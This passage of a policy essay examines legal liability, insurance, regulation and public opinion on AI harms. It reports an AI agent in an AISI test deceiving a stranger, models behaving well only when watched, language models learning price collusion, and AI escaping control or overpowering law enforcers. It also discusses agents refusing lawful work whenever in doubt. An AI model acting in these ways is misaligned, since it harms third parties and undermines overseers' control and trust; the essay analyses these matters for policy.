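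Anthropic, the model's developer, was further removed from the attack. It let a trusted tester run the model without some safeguards so that the tester could look for dangerous behaviour, which is very different from intending an attack on a stranger's project. Anthropic has used the word "recklessness" for Claude's behaviour in several other incidents, but it was describing how the model acted, whereas a court would ask what people at the company had foreseen.

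So probably nobody committed an offence, although AISI detected the conduct and easily identified the system responsible. The legal position may be different next time, because anyone who repeats this set-up after reading AISI's report will find it much harder to claim that they had not seen the risk.

### Assigning responsibility

Legislatures could close part of the gap by requiring only recklessness or negligence. Recklessness is already enough under New York's rent law. But an operator who never checks what an agent is doing is less likely to have seen a risk, and so less likely to count as reckless. A negligence standard avoids this problem because it depends on what a careful operator would have noticed. However, punishing people as criminals for honest mistakes is harsh, especially while there is little agreement on what careful use of an AI agent involves. Civil claims for negligence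 are milder, but they usually require actual damage, and AISI found none.

A negligence standard would also do little about collusive pricing. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not. A shopkeeper who asked the same question and got that answer would have taken more care than most, so negligence would be hard to prove.

Another option is vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong themselves. Applied to AI agents, it would put the cost on the business that profits from the agent, and victims would not have to prove what any manager knew. But vicarious liability normally depends on the employee having committed a wrong, and if software can't have a mental element, there may be no wrong for the business to be liable for. A legislature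 could solve this by treating the agent's act as if an employee had done it with the same apparent purpose. Small firms could reasonably object to paying for faults in a model they cannot inspect, and a firm with no assets could not pay anyway.

Under Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organisation commits an offence if an employee, agent or other "associated person" commits fraud to benefit the organisation. A company counts as large if it meets two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million, or more than 250 employees. Prosecutors don't have to show that senior managers knew. The company has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

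The law firm article *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (WilmerHale, 2026) gives the example of a listed company that uses AI to draft an announcement. The draft describes a major project as a signed and profitable contract. The finance director knows that the contract is still being negotiated but approves the draft, hoping to lift the share price and expecting to blame the software if anyone complains. A court could well find this dishonest, because fraud by false representation covers someone who knows that a statement might be misleading. The company would then need to prove that it had reasonable procedures, such as checking AI drafts against the underlying documents.

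This offence is useful against people who use AI to avoid blame. WilmerHale cites research suggesting that people are more willing to be dishonest when they delegate a task to AI, particularly when they can ask for a result, such as a positive investor update, without explicitly asking for a lie. Their prompts may also be evidence of what they wanted.

But prosecutors still have to prove that an associated person committed fraud. If the company's software had published the same announcement without the director seeing it, and nobody had known it was false, nobody would have acted dishonestly, so there would be no underlying fraud. Parliament could create a wider offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI agent, with the same "reasonable procedures" defence. That standard is flexible, which suits a fast-changing technology, but it could produce a lot of paperwork and little prevention,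 as Pol says anti-money-laundering rules have done.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes acting earlier, by having developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them not to. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes this point about agents working for governments. The proposal would also give agents legal duties without making them legal persons with rights. This could supply the element that vicarious liability lacks, because a court could find that an agent had broken a duty and then decide which person or company should answer for it.

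In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds the legal side of the idea workable but doubts the technical side. Research on how AI systems behave undermines the assumption that developers can build in lasting obedience. An agent might comply during testing and stop when no one is watching. AISI's experience gives this doubt some support. The institute had not told its agents to avoid deceiving real people, partly because this had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well.

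The law is also often unclear. An agent asked to recommend hotel prices or rents would have had to predict how judges would rule on a question that has divided them. An agent that refused whenever it was in doubt would also turn down a lot of lawful work. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their account as only a first step. Even a perfect version of it would not solve the pricing problem, because an agent that obeyed every law could still learn not to undercut its rival.

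## Catastrophic harms and the limits of punishment after the fact

In AISI's July 2026 test, a volunteer rejected the malicious code, and it caused no damage. If an AI system contributed to a pandemic or a long power grid failure, the cost of the damage could exceed everything its developer owned. Fines and damages would then deter much less, even if the law clearly covered the conduct and everyone knew who was responsible.

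The standard economic account of when to make people pay for harm afterwards, and when to regulate them beforehand, comes from Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. It compares the two on four points:

1. **Knowledge.** If companies understand a risk better than officials do, it makes sense to let them choose their own precautions and pay for any harm.
2. **Ability to pay.** Liability deters less if the harm could exceed the company's assets.
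3. **Chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Liability also deters less if victims can't tell who harmed them, or don't sue.
4. **Administrative cost.** Courts act only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful and careless companies alike.

Shavell concluded that societies were broadly right to leave ordinary accidents to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

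For catastrophic AI risks, knowledge and administrative cost favour liability. Developers know their own models better than any official does, and a lawsuit costs nothing until something goes wrong. The other two points favour regulation, most clearly when someone misuses a model. A terrorist who uses AI to help make a pathogen can't pay for the damage a pandemic causes and may not fear prison. Victims could sue the developer instead, but they would have to find out which model the terrorist used and show that the developer should have prevented the misuse. A law that deterred 99% of would-be scammers would be very successful, but deterrence has to work much better here because one undeterred person could be enough to start a pandemic.

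If a developer loses control of its own system, there may be no human wrongdoer, and the developer is the obvious party to sue. But it may not be able to pay for all the harm.

### A company that can't pay

Lawyers call people or companies judgment-proof if they can't pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

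Suppose an AI developer has assets of $5 billion, and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Extra testing would cost $100 million and halve that chance. The testing is worthwhile for society, since it prevents $500 million of expected harm. But the company can't lose more than $5 billion, so testing reduces its expected liability by only $25 million. It saves money by skipping the tests, even if a court is certain to hold it responsible. The testing would pay for itself only if the company had at least $20 billion to lose.

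The leading AI developers are worth far more than $5 billion, so they have better reasons to be careful than this invented company. But a severe pandemic could cost trillions. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in Noema that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, further damage doesn't affect the company's financial interests.

The calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell showed that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. In the example, testing would remove the company's whole expected liability instead of half of it, so it would be worthwhile for a company with $10 billion. But a court would have to decide what testing a careful developer would have done, and there is little established practice for testing the newest models.

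Compulsory insurance can solve the problem, but only if the insurer can check how careful the company is. A fair premium for full cover would be $1 billion without the testing and $500 million with it. If the insurer can check that the company ran the tests, the company saves $500 million on its premium by spending $100 million on testing. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the company loses even the weak incentive to test that it had before. Shavell's own example is a nuclear utility with net assets of $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover. The utility might then spend less on training its operators, because insurers can check equipment more easily than behaviour.

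Requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets would keep out judgment-proof ones. Shavell called this undiscriminating because it would also exclude small companies that could pay the expected cost of an accident but not the full cost if one happened. The threat of prison could influence executives who would otherwise risk only their company's money, but prosecutors would face the difficulties over intent that arise with AI agents.

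### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. Weil proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, when they cause a smaller accident they can pay for. Courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, if the accident showed that the developer had also risked a catastrophe.

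For example, suppose that deploying a model in a certain way has a one-in-ten chance of causing a minor accident and a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion. To make the developer bear all of that expected cost, a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages for the minor accident, because the accident has only a one-in-ten chance of happening.

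That sum could bankrupt the developer after a minor accident, so the proposal also needs insurance. In a February 2026 talk at Harvard College, Weil proposed combining punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that increase as models become more dangerous. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, with no record of past AI catastrophes to base it on. If the true chance in the example were one in 100,000 rather than one in 10,000, the damages would be ten times too high.

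The independent researcher Cristian Trout raises other objections in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). Using punitive damages this way would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Accidents that reliably indicate a catastrophic risk may also be hard to find, and developers would get only an indirect and noisy signal about what to fix.

In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks if small accidents are unlikely to precede the large one. A discussion on LessWrong, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, raises the related problem that developers might work hard to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the catastrophe. Weil answers that damages for a small accident should depend heavily on how much preventing it would also reduce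 the larger risk. That principle is right, but it makes the jury's task even harder.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil has good reason not to wait, since Congress may take years to pass a law. But the proposal also involves waiting, because it needs courts to do something new, and they can't start until a suitable accident leads to a case before them.

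### What nuclear power did

The nuclear industry has faced the risk of rare but enormous accidents from the start. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting the industry's American liability system to AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. They alone would be liable, up to a cap, and they would have to carry insurance.

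A liability cap combined with compulsory insurance increases the amount at stake if the cap is well above the value of what the company owns, since the company can otherwise lose no more than that. With a cap of $50 billion in the example, the fair premium would be $500 million without testing and $250 million with it. The saving would still exceed the cost of the tests, and the insurer would need only half as much money to cover the worst case.

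Trout expects insurers to act partly as regulators. They would have almost no past accidents to calculate from, so they would need to inspect developers and model how a disaster might happen. No single insurer could cover such losses, so insurers would have to pool their money, and a pool has more reason than competing insurers to fund safety research. American nuclear insurers employ specialised engineers to inspect power stations. The nuclear industry also created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which once got a utility's top executives dismissed by telling the board and the federal regulator about warnings the executives had ignored.

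But nuclear insurers have always worked alongside a government regulator that licenses every reactor, so the precedent supports adding insurance to rules that apply before any harm occurs. Trout doesn't claim that insurance could fully replace regulation. Inspectors can also return to the same reactor year after year, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months.

Insurance can't cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that it could help indirectly, because precautions against large insurable disasters should also reduce any related risk of extinction. This argument has the same weakness as Weil's proposal, since it depends on the smaller risk resembling the larger one. For risks that no private insurer will cover, Trout suggests that the government act as insurer, charge developers fees based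 on the danger they create, and spend the money on research to reduce it.

### Is AI a normal technology?

If liability isn't enough, governments can restrict dangerous models or prepare society to cope with them. The best-known case for preparation is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because organisations had to rearrange their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

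Against deliberate misuse, they think that training models to refuse harmful requests will never be the main protection, because a model asked for a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. They would put most defences at later stages of an attack, for example spam filters against fraudulent emails and checks on people who order materials for a biological weapon.

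In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson praised the essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, then asked what would happen if it was wrong. He contrasted it with the view that AI systems will soon build better versions of themselves and acquire abilities that strain the economy, the law and government. He cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put the chance of such self-improvement by 2028 at 60%.

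Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say Thompson agrees with them about jobs but not about safety, because Thompson thinks AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee. Thompson wrote that treating AI as abnormal "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" against selling products it considers too dangerous, and concluded that AI is abnormal. Kapoor and Narayanan infer that Thompson supports such regulations, but they say Thompson's essay is vague about what the regulations would be.

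They define extraordinary action by three features. It restricts people because of harm that officials expect but no one has demonstrated. It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose customer might commit a crime. And it bypasses normal government process, for instance through emergency powers. A measure doesn't need all three to count as extraordinary, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

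Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. After computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, for example, software companies released security updates faster and paid people to report flaws, and governments didn't restrict access to the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

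Their position resembles the normal-mechanisms argument, but they don't claim that present institutions are good enough. They acknowledge that attackers can use a new ability at once, without the slow reorganisation that delays businesses. They say "we are not great at normal policymaking" and call the government's record on resilience underwhelming. They want heavy public investment, and warn that without it governments may be forced into extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well.

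This concession weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's case more than they acknowledge. Resilience requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to work together for years. GAO found that 13 federal agencies had no common strategy even against scams, and agencies would probably not coordinate better against a pandemic that hasn't happened. Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that a government too disorganised to fund hospital security won't run a good licensing system for AI either.

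Two of their three features can also apply to their own proposals. A legal duty to screen DNA orders, even if Congress passed it in the normal way, would take effect before any attack and burden laboratories that have done nothing wrong. It would still be far milder than a ban on releasing models, because it affects one industry at the point where an attacker needs a physical product. The definition works as a scale, as they intended, but resilience and regulation can be close together on it.

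### The ban on Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Companies with early access warned that it could endanger critical infrastructure. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), the White House set up a voluntary process in early June for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

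The ban had all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's features, and it supports their worry about arbitrary power. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that a company's relations with the government may have mattered as much as the safety of its model. But the ban also supports Thompson's view that a new model can create an emergency for a government. Leicht and Phillips-Robins conclude that officials without expertise, tests or agreed standards have to choose between a crackdown and doing nothing. Having these in place beforehand would make a ban less likely.

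### What a few months are worth

Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical objection to restricting models is that restrictions don't last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the techniques for building AI are well known. They say open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones.

The evidence since then mostly supports them. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos. That October, The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reported that the model scored 81% on a hacking test, up from its predecessor's 33%. It would have scored 90.5% if Moonshot hadn't removed material about cyberattacks from its training. The results show how quickly dangerous skills reach models that nobody can recall,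 though they don't show that Kimi matches Mythos. Kimi is further behind if we count the stronger models that leading developers haven't released.

A gap of several months can still be very useful. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used their early access to Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks might have been all that defenders needed. If open models stay six months behind, defenders get six months' warning of each new ability. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, saying that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

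The same six months would help much less against a biological weapon. Developing vaccines, stockpiling protective equipment and setting up surveillance for new pathogens all take longer, so governments would have to begin before a dangerous model existed. This supports the case for resilience, but it also means acting on a harm that nobody has yet demonstrated. Kapoor and Narayanan say AI creates no new need for these defences, because society should protect itself against bioterrorism anyway. The same defences do work whether or not the attacker used AI, but if AI gives more people the necessary knowledge, defences that were adequate for a handful of capable attackers may not be enough.

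Kapoor and Narayanan are less convincing about loss of control. Their 2025 essay considers catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions. They call this risk speculative, meaning that further research might show it to be zero, as astronomers' measurements did for an asteroid that briefly seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. They expect organisations to give a system important tasks only after it has behaved reliably in less important ones.

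That process can fail, as it did at AISI in July 2026. The institute trusted a more capable model because earlier models had behaved well, and the new model then deceived a stranger. AISI noticed and stopped it, as Kapoor and Narayanan would predict, and the incident was far from catastrophic. But it is a reason to doubt that good behaviour in small tasks reliably predicts behaviour in larger ones.

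### Could the law restrain AI systems themselves?

Some people extend the argument for existing institutions to AI systems that might try to take power from humans, as the economist Robin Hanson did in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*. Hanson wrote that someone who has to move to another country will care more about whether its people trade peacefully and obey the law than about whether they share the newcomer's values. Humans already live among strangers who want different things, and the law stops most of them from robbing each other. Hanson therefore thought it more important that people and machines share a good system of law than that machines have the right values.

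Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, makes a related comparison between AI and corporations in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Corporations pursue goals that differ from society's, and they can do things that no individual can. The usual argument that AI will destroy humanity would seem to apply to them too, yet few people expect that of corporations. Grace recognises that there may be relevant differences, such as corporations being made up of humans, but says the argument about AI then has to rely on those differences explicitly.

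The main reply is that law binds only actors weaker than its enforcers. An AI system that could disable the police, or persuade them to do nothing, would face no chance of punishment, so in Becker's model the severity of the sanction wouldn't matter. Hanson saw part of this problem, noting that a country might worry about immigrants who could vote to overturn its laws or might revolt.

Corporations are easier to control because they depend on people. Employees can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or testify in court, and directors can go to prison. A company run entirely by copies of one AI model would have none of these internal checks. Even human corporations have sometimes become too powerful for the law to control. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India, where the people it ruled had no court strong enough to stop it. The British government eventually took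 over the company's powers, which it could do because it was still stronger.

Hanson's argument is stronger if there are many AI systems with different owners and goals. They would need contracts and property rights to deal with each other, and might protect a legal system that also protected humans. Together, they could then enforce the law against any one of them. But this works only if they don't collude against humans. In experiments, language models have learned to keep prices high or divide up a market without an explicit agreement. AI systems could also follow the law among themselves but deny humans its protection, as many human societies have done to outsiders.

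So law may restrain AI systems as long as humans, with the help of other AI systems, can detect and stop violations. But law can't preserve that ability, which would depend on earlier decisions, such as how thoroughly people test a model and what they allow it to control.

### Rules that apply before any harm

Several governments have begun to regulate those decisions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone make biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety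 incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. SB 53 also protects employees who reveal serious dangers.

SB 53 mostly requires developers to make disclosures and keep their own promises, but doesn't set a standard that those promises must meet. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If the invented company had promised its $100 million of testing, that fine would hardly deter it from skipping the tests. The reports may be more valuable, since officials could learn from them about near misses that would otherwise stay secret. Weil's punitive damages would also require someone to find out about such incidents.

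The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must test the model, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks that testing finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the act's timetable gave the European Commission the power to impose fines a year later. The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

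A 3% fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion is $600 million, so a one-in-six chance of being fined would be enough to make the $100 million of testing worthwhile. Unlike a court after a catastrophe, the Commission can fine a company for skipping a precaution while the company still has the money to pay. But officials have to know which precautions are worth requiring (the first of Shavell's four points), and the companies they regulate usually know more.

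The U.S. federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before it is decided what the auditors should check.

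The accord could still produce information that no court would see until after an accident. But a company that breaks a voluntary promise may face no penalty, and the companies named don't include Moonshot or any other Chinese developer. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can also remove whatever safeguards it has, and a hospital or a power company has to rely on its own defences against that person.

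## What the public expects institutions to do about unfamiliar risks

Legislators decide whether AI developers must test a model before releasing it or only answer for the damage later, and they pay attention to what voters fear. Long before anyone polled the public about AI, psychologists studied why people demand strict control of some hazards and tolerate others, and their findings help explain the polls.

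### Dread, novelty and trust

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on qualities such as how new and how controllable they were. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so two broad dimensions captured most of the variation. The first, which Slovic called dread, is high for hazards that feel uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, or endanger some people for the benefit of others. The second is how unknown a hazard is, and it is high for new hazards with invisible or delayed effects.

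Slovic found that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated. He attributed the desire for strict regulation mainly to dread, although his work is often taken to show that people want it for anything dreaded and unfamiliar. Experts' risk ratings mostly followed the number of deaths they expected in a year.

Unfamiliarity matters more once something goes wrong. Slovic argued that a small accident in a poorly understood system can alarm people more than a deadly train crash, because they take it as a sign of worse to come. AISI's July 2026 test, in which an AI agent deceived a stranger, was an accident of this kind. It did no damage but suggested what a similar agent might do elsewhere. Weil's proposal to make developers pay heavily for near misses relies on much the same reasoning.

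If Slovic's pattern holds for AI, people will probably support strict rules most strongly where a model might help someone start a pandemic or might escape human control. Their support is likely to be weaker for online fraud, which is common, familiar and rarely fatal.

People who know little about a hazard have to rely on whoever is in charge of it. In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) found that people's trust in the authorities was closely related to how risky they thought a technology was, but only when they knew little about it. This suggests that a voter's view of AI may partly reflect their view of the government.

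Giving people more information doesn't necessarily make them agree. Kahan and colleagues tested this in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), when most Americans knew little about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. People who received no information had similar opinions whatever their values. Among those who read a short, balanced description, people who valued private enterprise and traditional authority saw more benefit, while people with egalitarian and communal values saw more risk.

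### Ratings of AI by the public and by experts

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, researchers in Germany, applied Slovic's approach to AI in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked 1,100 people to each rate 15 of 71 short statements about the next decade, such as "AI raises living standards", for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. Perceived risks and benefits together accounted for 96.4% of the differences in value between statements, and benefits counted for more. The perceived likelihood of a development had no significant effect on how much people valued it.

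The 96.4% is less impressive than it looks because it is based on average scores for the statements, which hide disagreement between individuals. People also tend to rate whatever they dislike as both risky and useless, so these scores may reflect a general feeling about AI more than a careful weighing of risks and benefits. The result for likelihood is more useful here because it shows that people can expect something to happen without wanting it. A poll about what people expect therefore can't replace one about what they want.

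*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The experts expected more of the AI developments they rated to happen, and saw less risk and more benefit in them. But the two groups gave similar ratings to some developments, including criminal use of AI. They disagreed more about AI deciding court cases or making political decisions. The similar ratings make it harder to dismiss public worry about AI-assisted crime as ignorance, though the study doesn't show what either group wanted the police to do about it.

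Americans may differ more from experts on the worst kinds of misuse. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts about 18 risks. Both groups thought catastrophes such as the collapse of civilisation were less likely than economic or ethical harms, but more damaging. Voters rated the risks as both more likely and more damaging than experts did, and the gap was particularly wide for misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons. Only 1.5% of the 8,000 experts the researchers emailed took part, and those who did may not be typical of the field.

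### Extinction and nearer harms

The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the concern that warnings about human extinction distract the public from harms AI is already causing. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms such as discrimination, or the benefits of AI. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more afraid of them, but still worried much more about present harms.

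Campaigners who warn about extinction probably don't reduce public demand for action on scams. People can worry about both, but a government that spends money on testing models can't spend the same money on fraud investigators. Hoes and Gilardi measured people's concern, not how they would divide the money.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In one survey, 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports on a new sample, in which 31.2% disagreed and explained why. Of these, 36% said other problems mattered more, 23.4% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet, and 8.8% said AI would remain under human control. These groups are small. Two people made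 up 0.6% of those who disagreed, which implies roughly 330 people in all and about 30 who mentioned control.

The "not yet" answers resemble the last premise of the normal-mechanisms argument, that institutions can fix a gap when it appears. Rethink Priorities noticed that many respondents thought AI's present limits were enough reason not to worry now, but didn't explain why there would be time to act later. The public may be underestimating how quickly AI is changing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which public forecasts of AI capabilities matched experts' only 9% of the time. When the forecasts differed, the public usually predicted slower progress.

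Hardly any of the quoted answers mention existing law. Most people who expected humans to stay in control thought AI could only do what its programmers told it to, and fewer said society could and would regulate it. This suggests most people don't think of courts and police when they hear about extinction, though the researchers didn't ask about either.

People may also want regulation without caring much about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In a separate test on 1,063 people, campaign messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers want to mobilise the public, so they had reason to hope that AI would rank higher. They argue that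 when voters don't treat an issue as important, elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome. If so, a legislator can probably ignore a large majority on AI more safely than a smaller majority on unemployment.

### Support for regulation

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters conducted on June 10 and 11, 2026. The institute, which favours regulation, asked them to choose between two policies at a time.

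| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required or voluntary review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |

A ban on more powerful AI systems until research proved them safe won easily against no regulation, but had only 21% support against mandatory standards. Similarly, 57% preferred to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but this fell to 38% when the alternative came with safeguards. Support for a policy in these polls therefore depends heavily on the alternative offered.

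The institute recruited voters from online panels that people choose to join. Its stated margin of error of 4.2 percentage points doesn't account for how those people might differ from everyone else. But even a fairly large error wouldn't reverse a result of 78% to 8%, so the poll is good evidence that most voters prefer rules when given these two options.

Letting people say they are unsure can also change a poll's result. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in a nationally representative survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. In June, a poll of 2,585 people for The Center Square, a news service, found that only 45% of registered voters thought there was too little regulation. The three answers reported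 in that poll add up to 81%, so almost a fifth of voters apparently gave no opinion, compared with hardly anyone in the Annenberg survey. Among voters who gave an opinion, 56% said there was too little regulation, so missing opinions would explain about half of the 20-point gap. The rest could come from differences in wording or in who took part.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of the 1,690 people surveyed in June 2026 supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release, while 11% opposed it and none were recorded as unsure. But when asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough, an option the question offered. These answers are consistent, since people often want an inspector because they can't judge for themselves. The survey shows broad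 support for independent review but gives officials little guidance on who should carry it out.

People tend to support regulating AI even after hearing the arguments against doing so. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, who read briefings and arguments that experts from both sides had checked. One proposal was a government test for AI programs that make important decisions about people, for example in hiring or banking. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against the test convincing, including that it would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing, including that prevention is better than reacting after serious harm. In the end, 79% supported the test.

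The parties were also close after reading the arguments, with 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats in favour. Kahan and colleagues found a different pattern for nanotechnology, but they measured values rather than party, and the Maryland researchers had no comparison group that skipped the briefing. The test would check whether a program might break current regulations, so respondents could have wanted existing rules applied earlier without wanting many new ones.

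In another survey, Verasight found that 54% of Republicans wanted significant regulation of AI. Pharmaceuticals were the only other industry that a majority of them wanted significantly regulated, so Republican support does not simply reflect enthusiasm for regulation in general.

*Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), from the free-speech group FIRE, reports that 72% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about everyday uses of AI. Most also wanted legislators to protect free speech when writing AI laws, and worried that officials might use such laws to stifle criticism. People can support safety tests and still worry about censorship, so a poll that asks about only one of these will make public opinion look simpler than it is.

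The public is even more dissatisfied with the government's response to scams. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 82% said the government was doing too little to prevent scammers from reaching people, including 87% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans. That is well above the 65% who told Annenberg the government had done too little to regulate AI, although Slovic's pattern would suggest the opposite. The comparison is rough because the surveys used different wording and almost nobody would object to stopping scammers. Personal experience may also matter more than dread, since 41% of adults said scammers tried to contact them at least once a day.

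### Nobody offered better enforcement

None of the choices the AI Policy Institute published from its poll included better enforcement of existing law, so voters who wanted more fraud investigators but no new rules for AI could not choose that. The closest option was no regulation, which left users responsible for any illegal activity, roughly as the ban on fraud already does. The poll's mandatory standards were also meant to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, so a voter could want them for those dangers while thinking existing law was enough for fraud.

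The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey in 47 countries, comes closer to testing the argument that normal mechanisms are enough. It combined responses to four statements, including that current law helps ensure the use of AI is safe. On average, 43% agreed, with 29% agreeing in the United States and 73% in India. Most people outside a handful of countries therefore don't presume that existing controls are adequate, but the combined score doesn't show whether they think the law has gaps or the authorities fail to enforce it.

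The same survey found that 83% of people knew of no law, regulation or policy that applied to AI in their country. They probably thought the question was about laws written for AI, but they may not have realised that general laws also apply, such as fraud law when someone uses a chatbot to steal. Either way, their belief that the law is inadequate can't be based on much knowledge of what it covers.

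Respondents could also agree with more than one answer about who should regulate AI. 76% supported international law, 69% the government or existing regulators, and 64% a dedicated AI regulator. In Australia, 80% expected the government and existing regulators to oversee AI, but only 30% thought current law and safeguards were adequate, according to *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). Many Australians seem to want existing institutions strengthened to oversee AI, but the survey doesn't show whether that means more staff or more legal powers.

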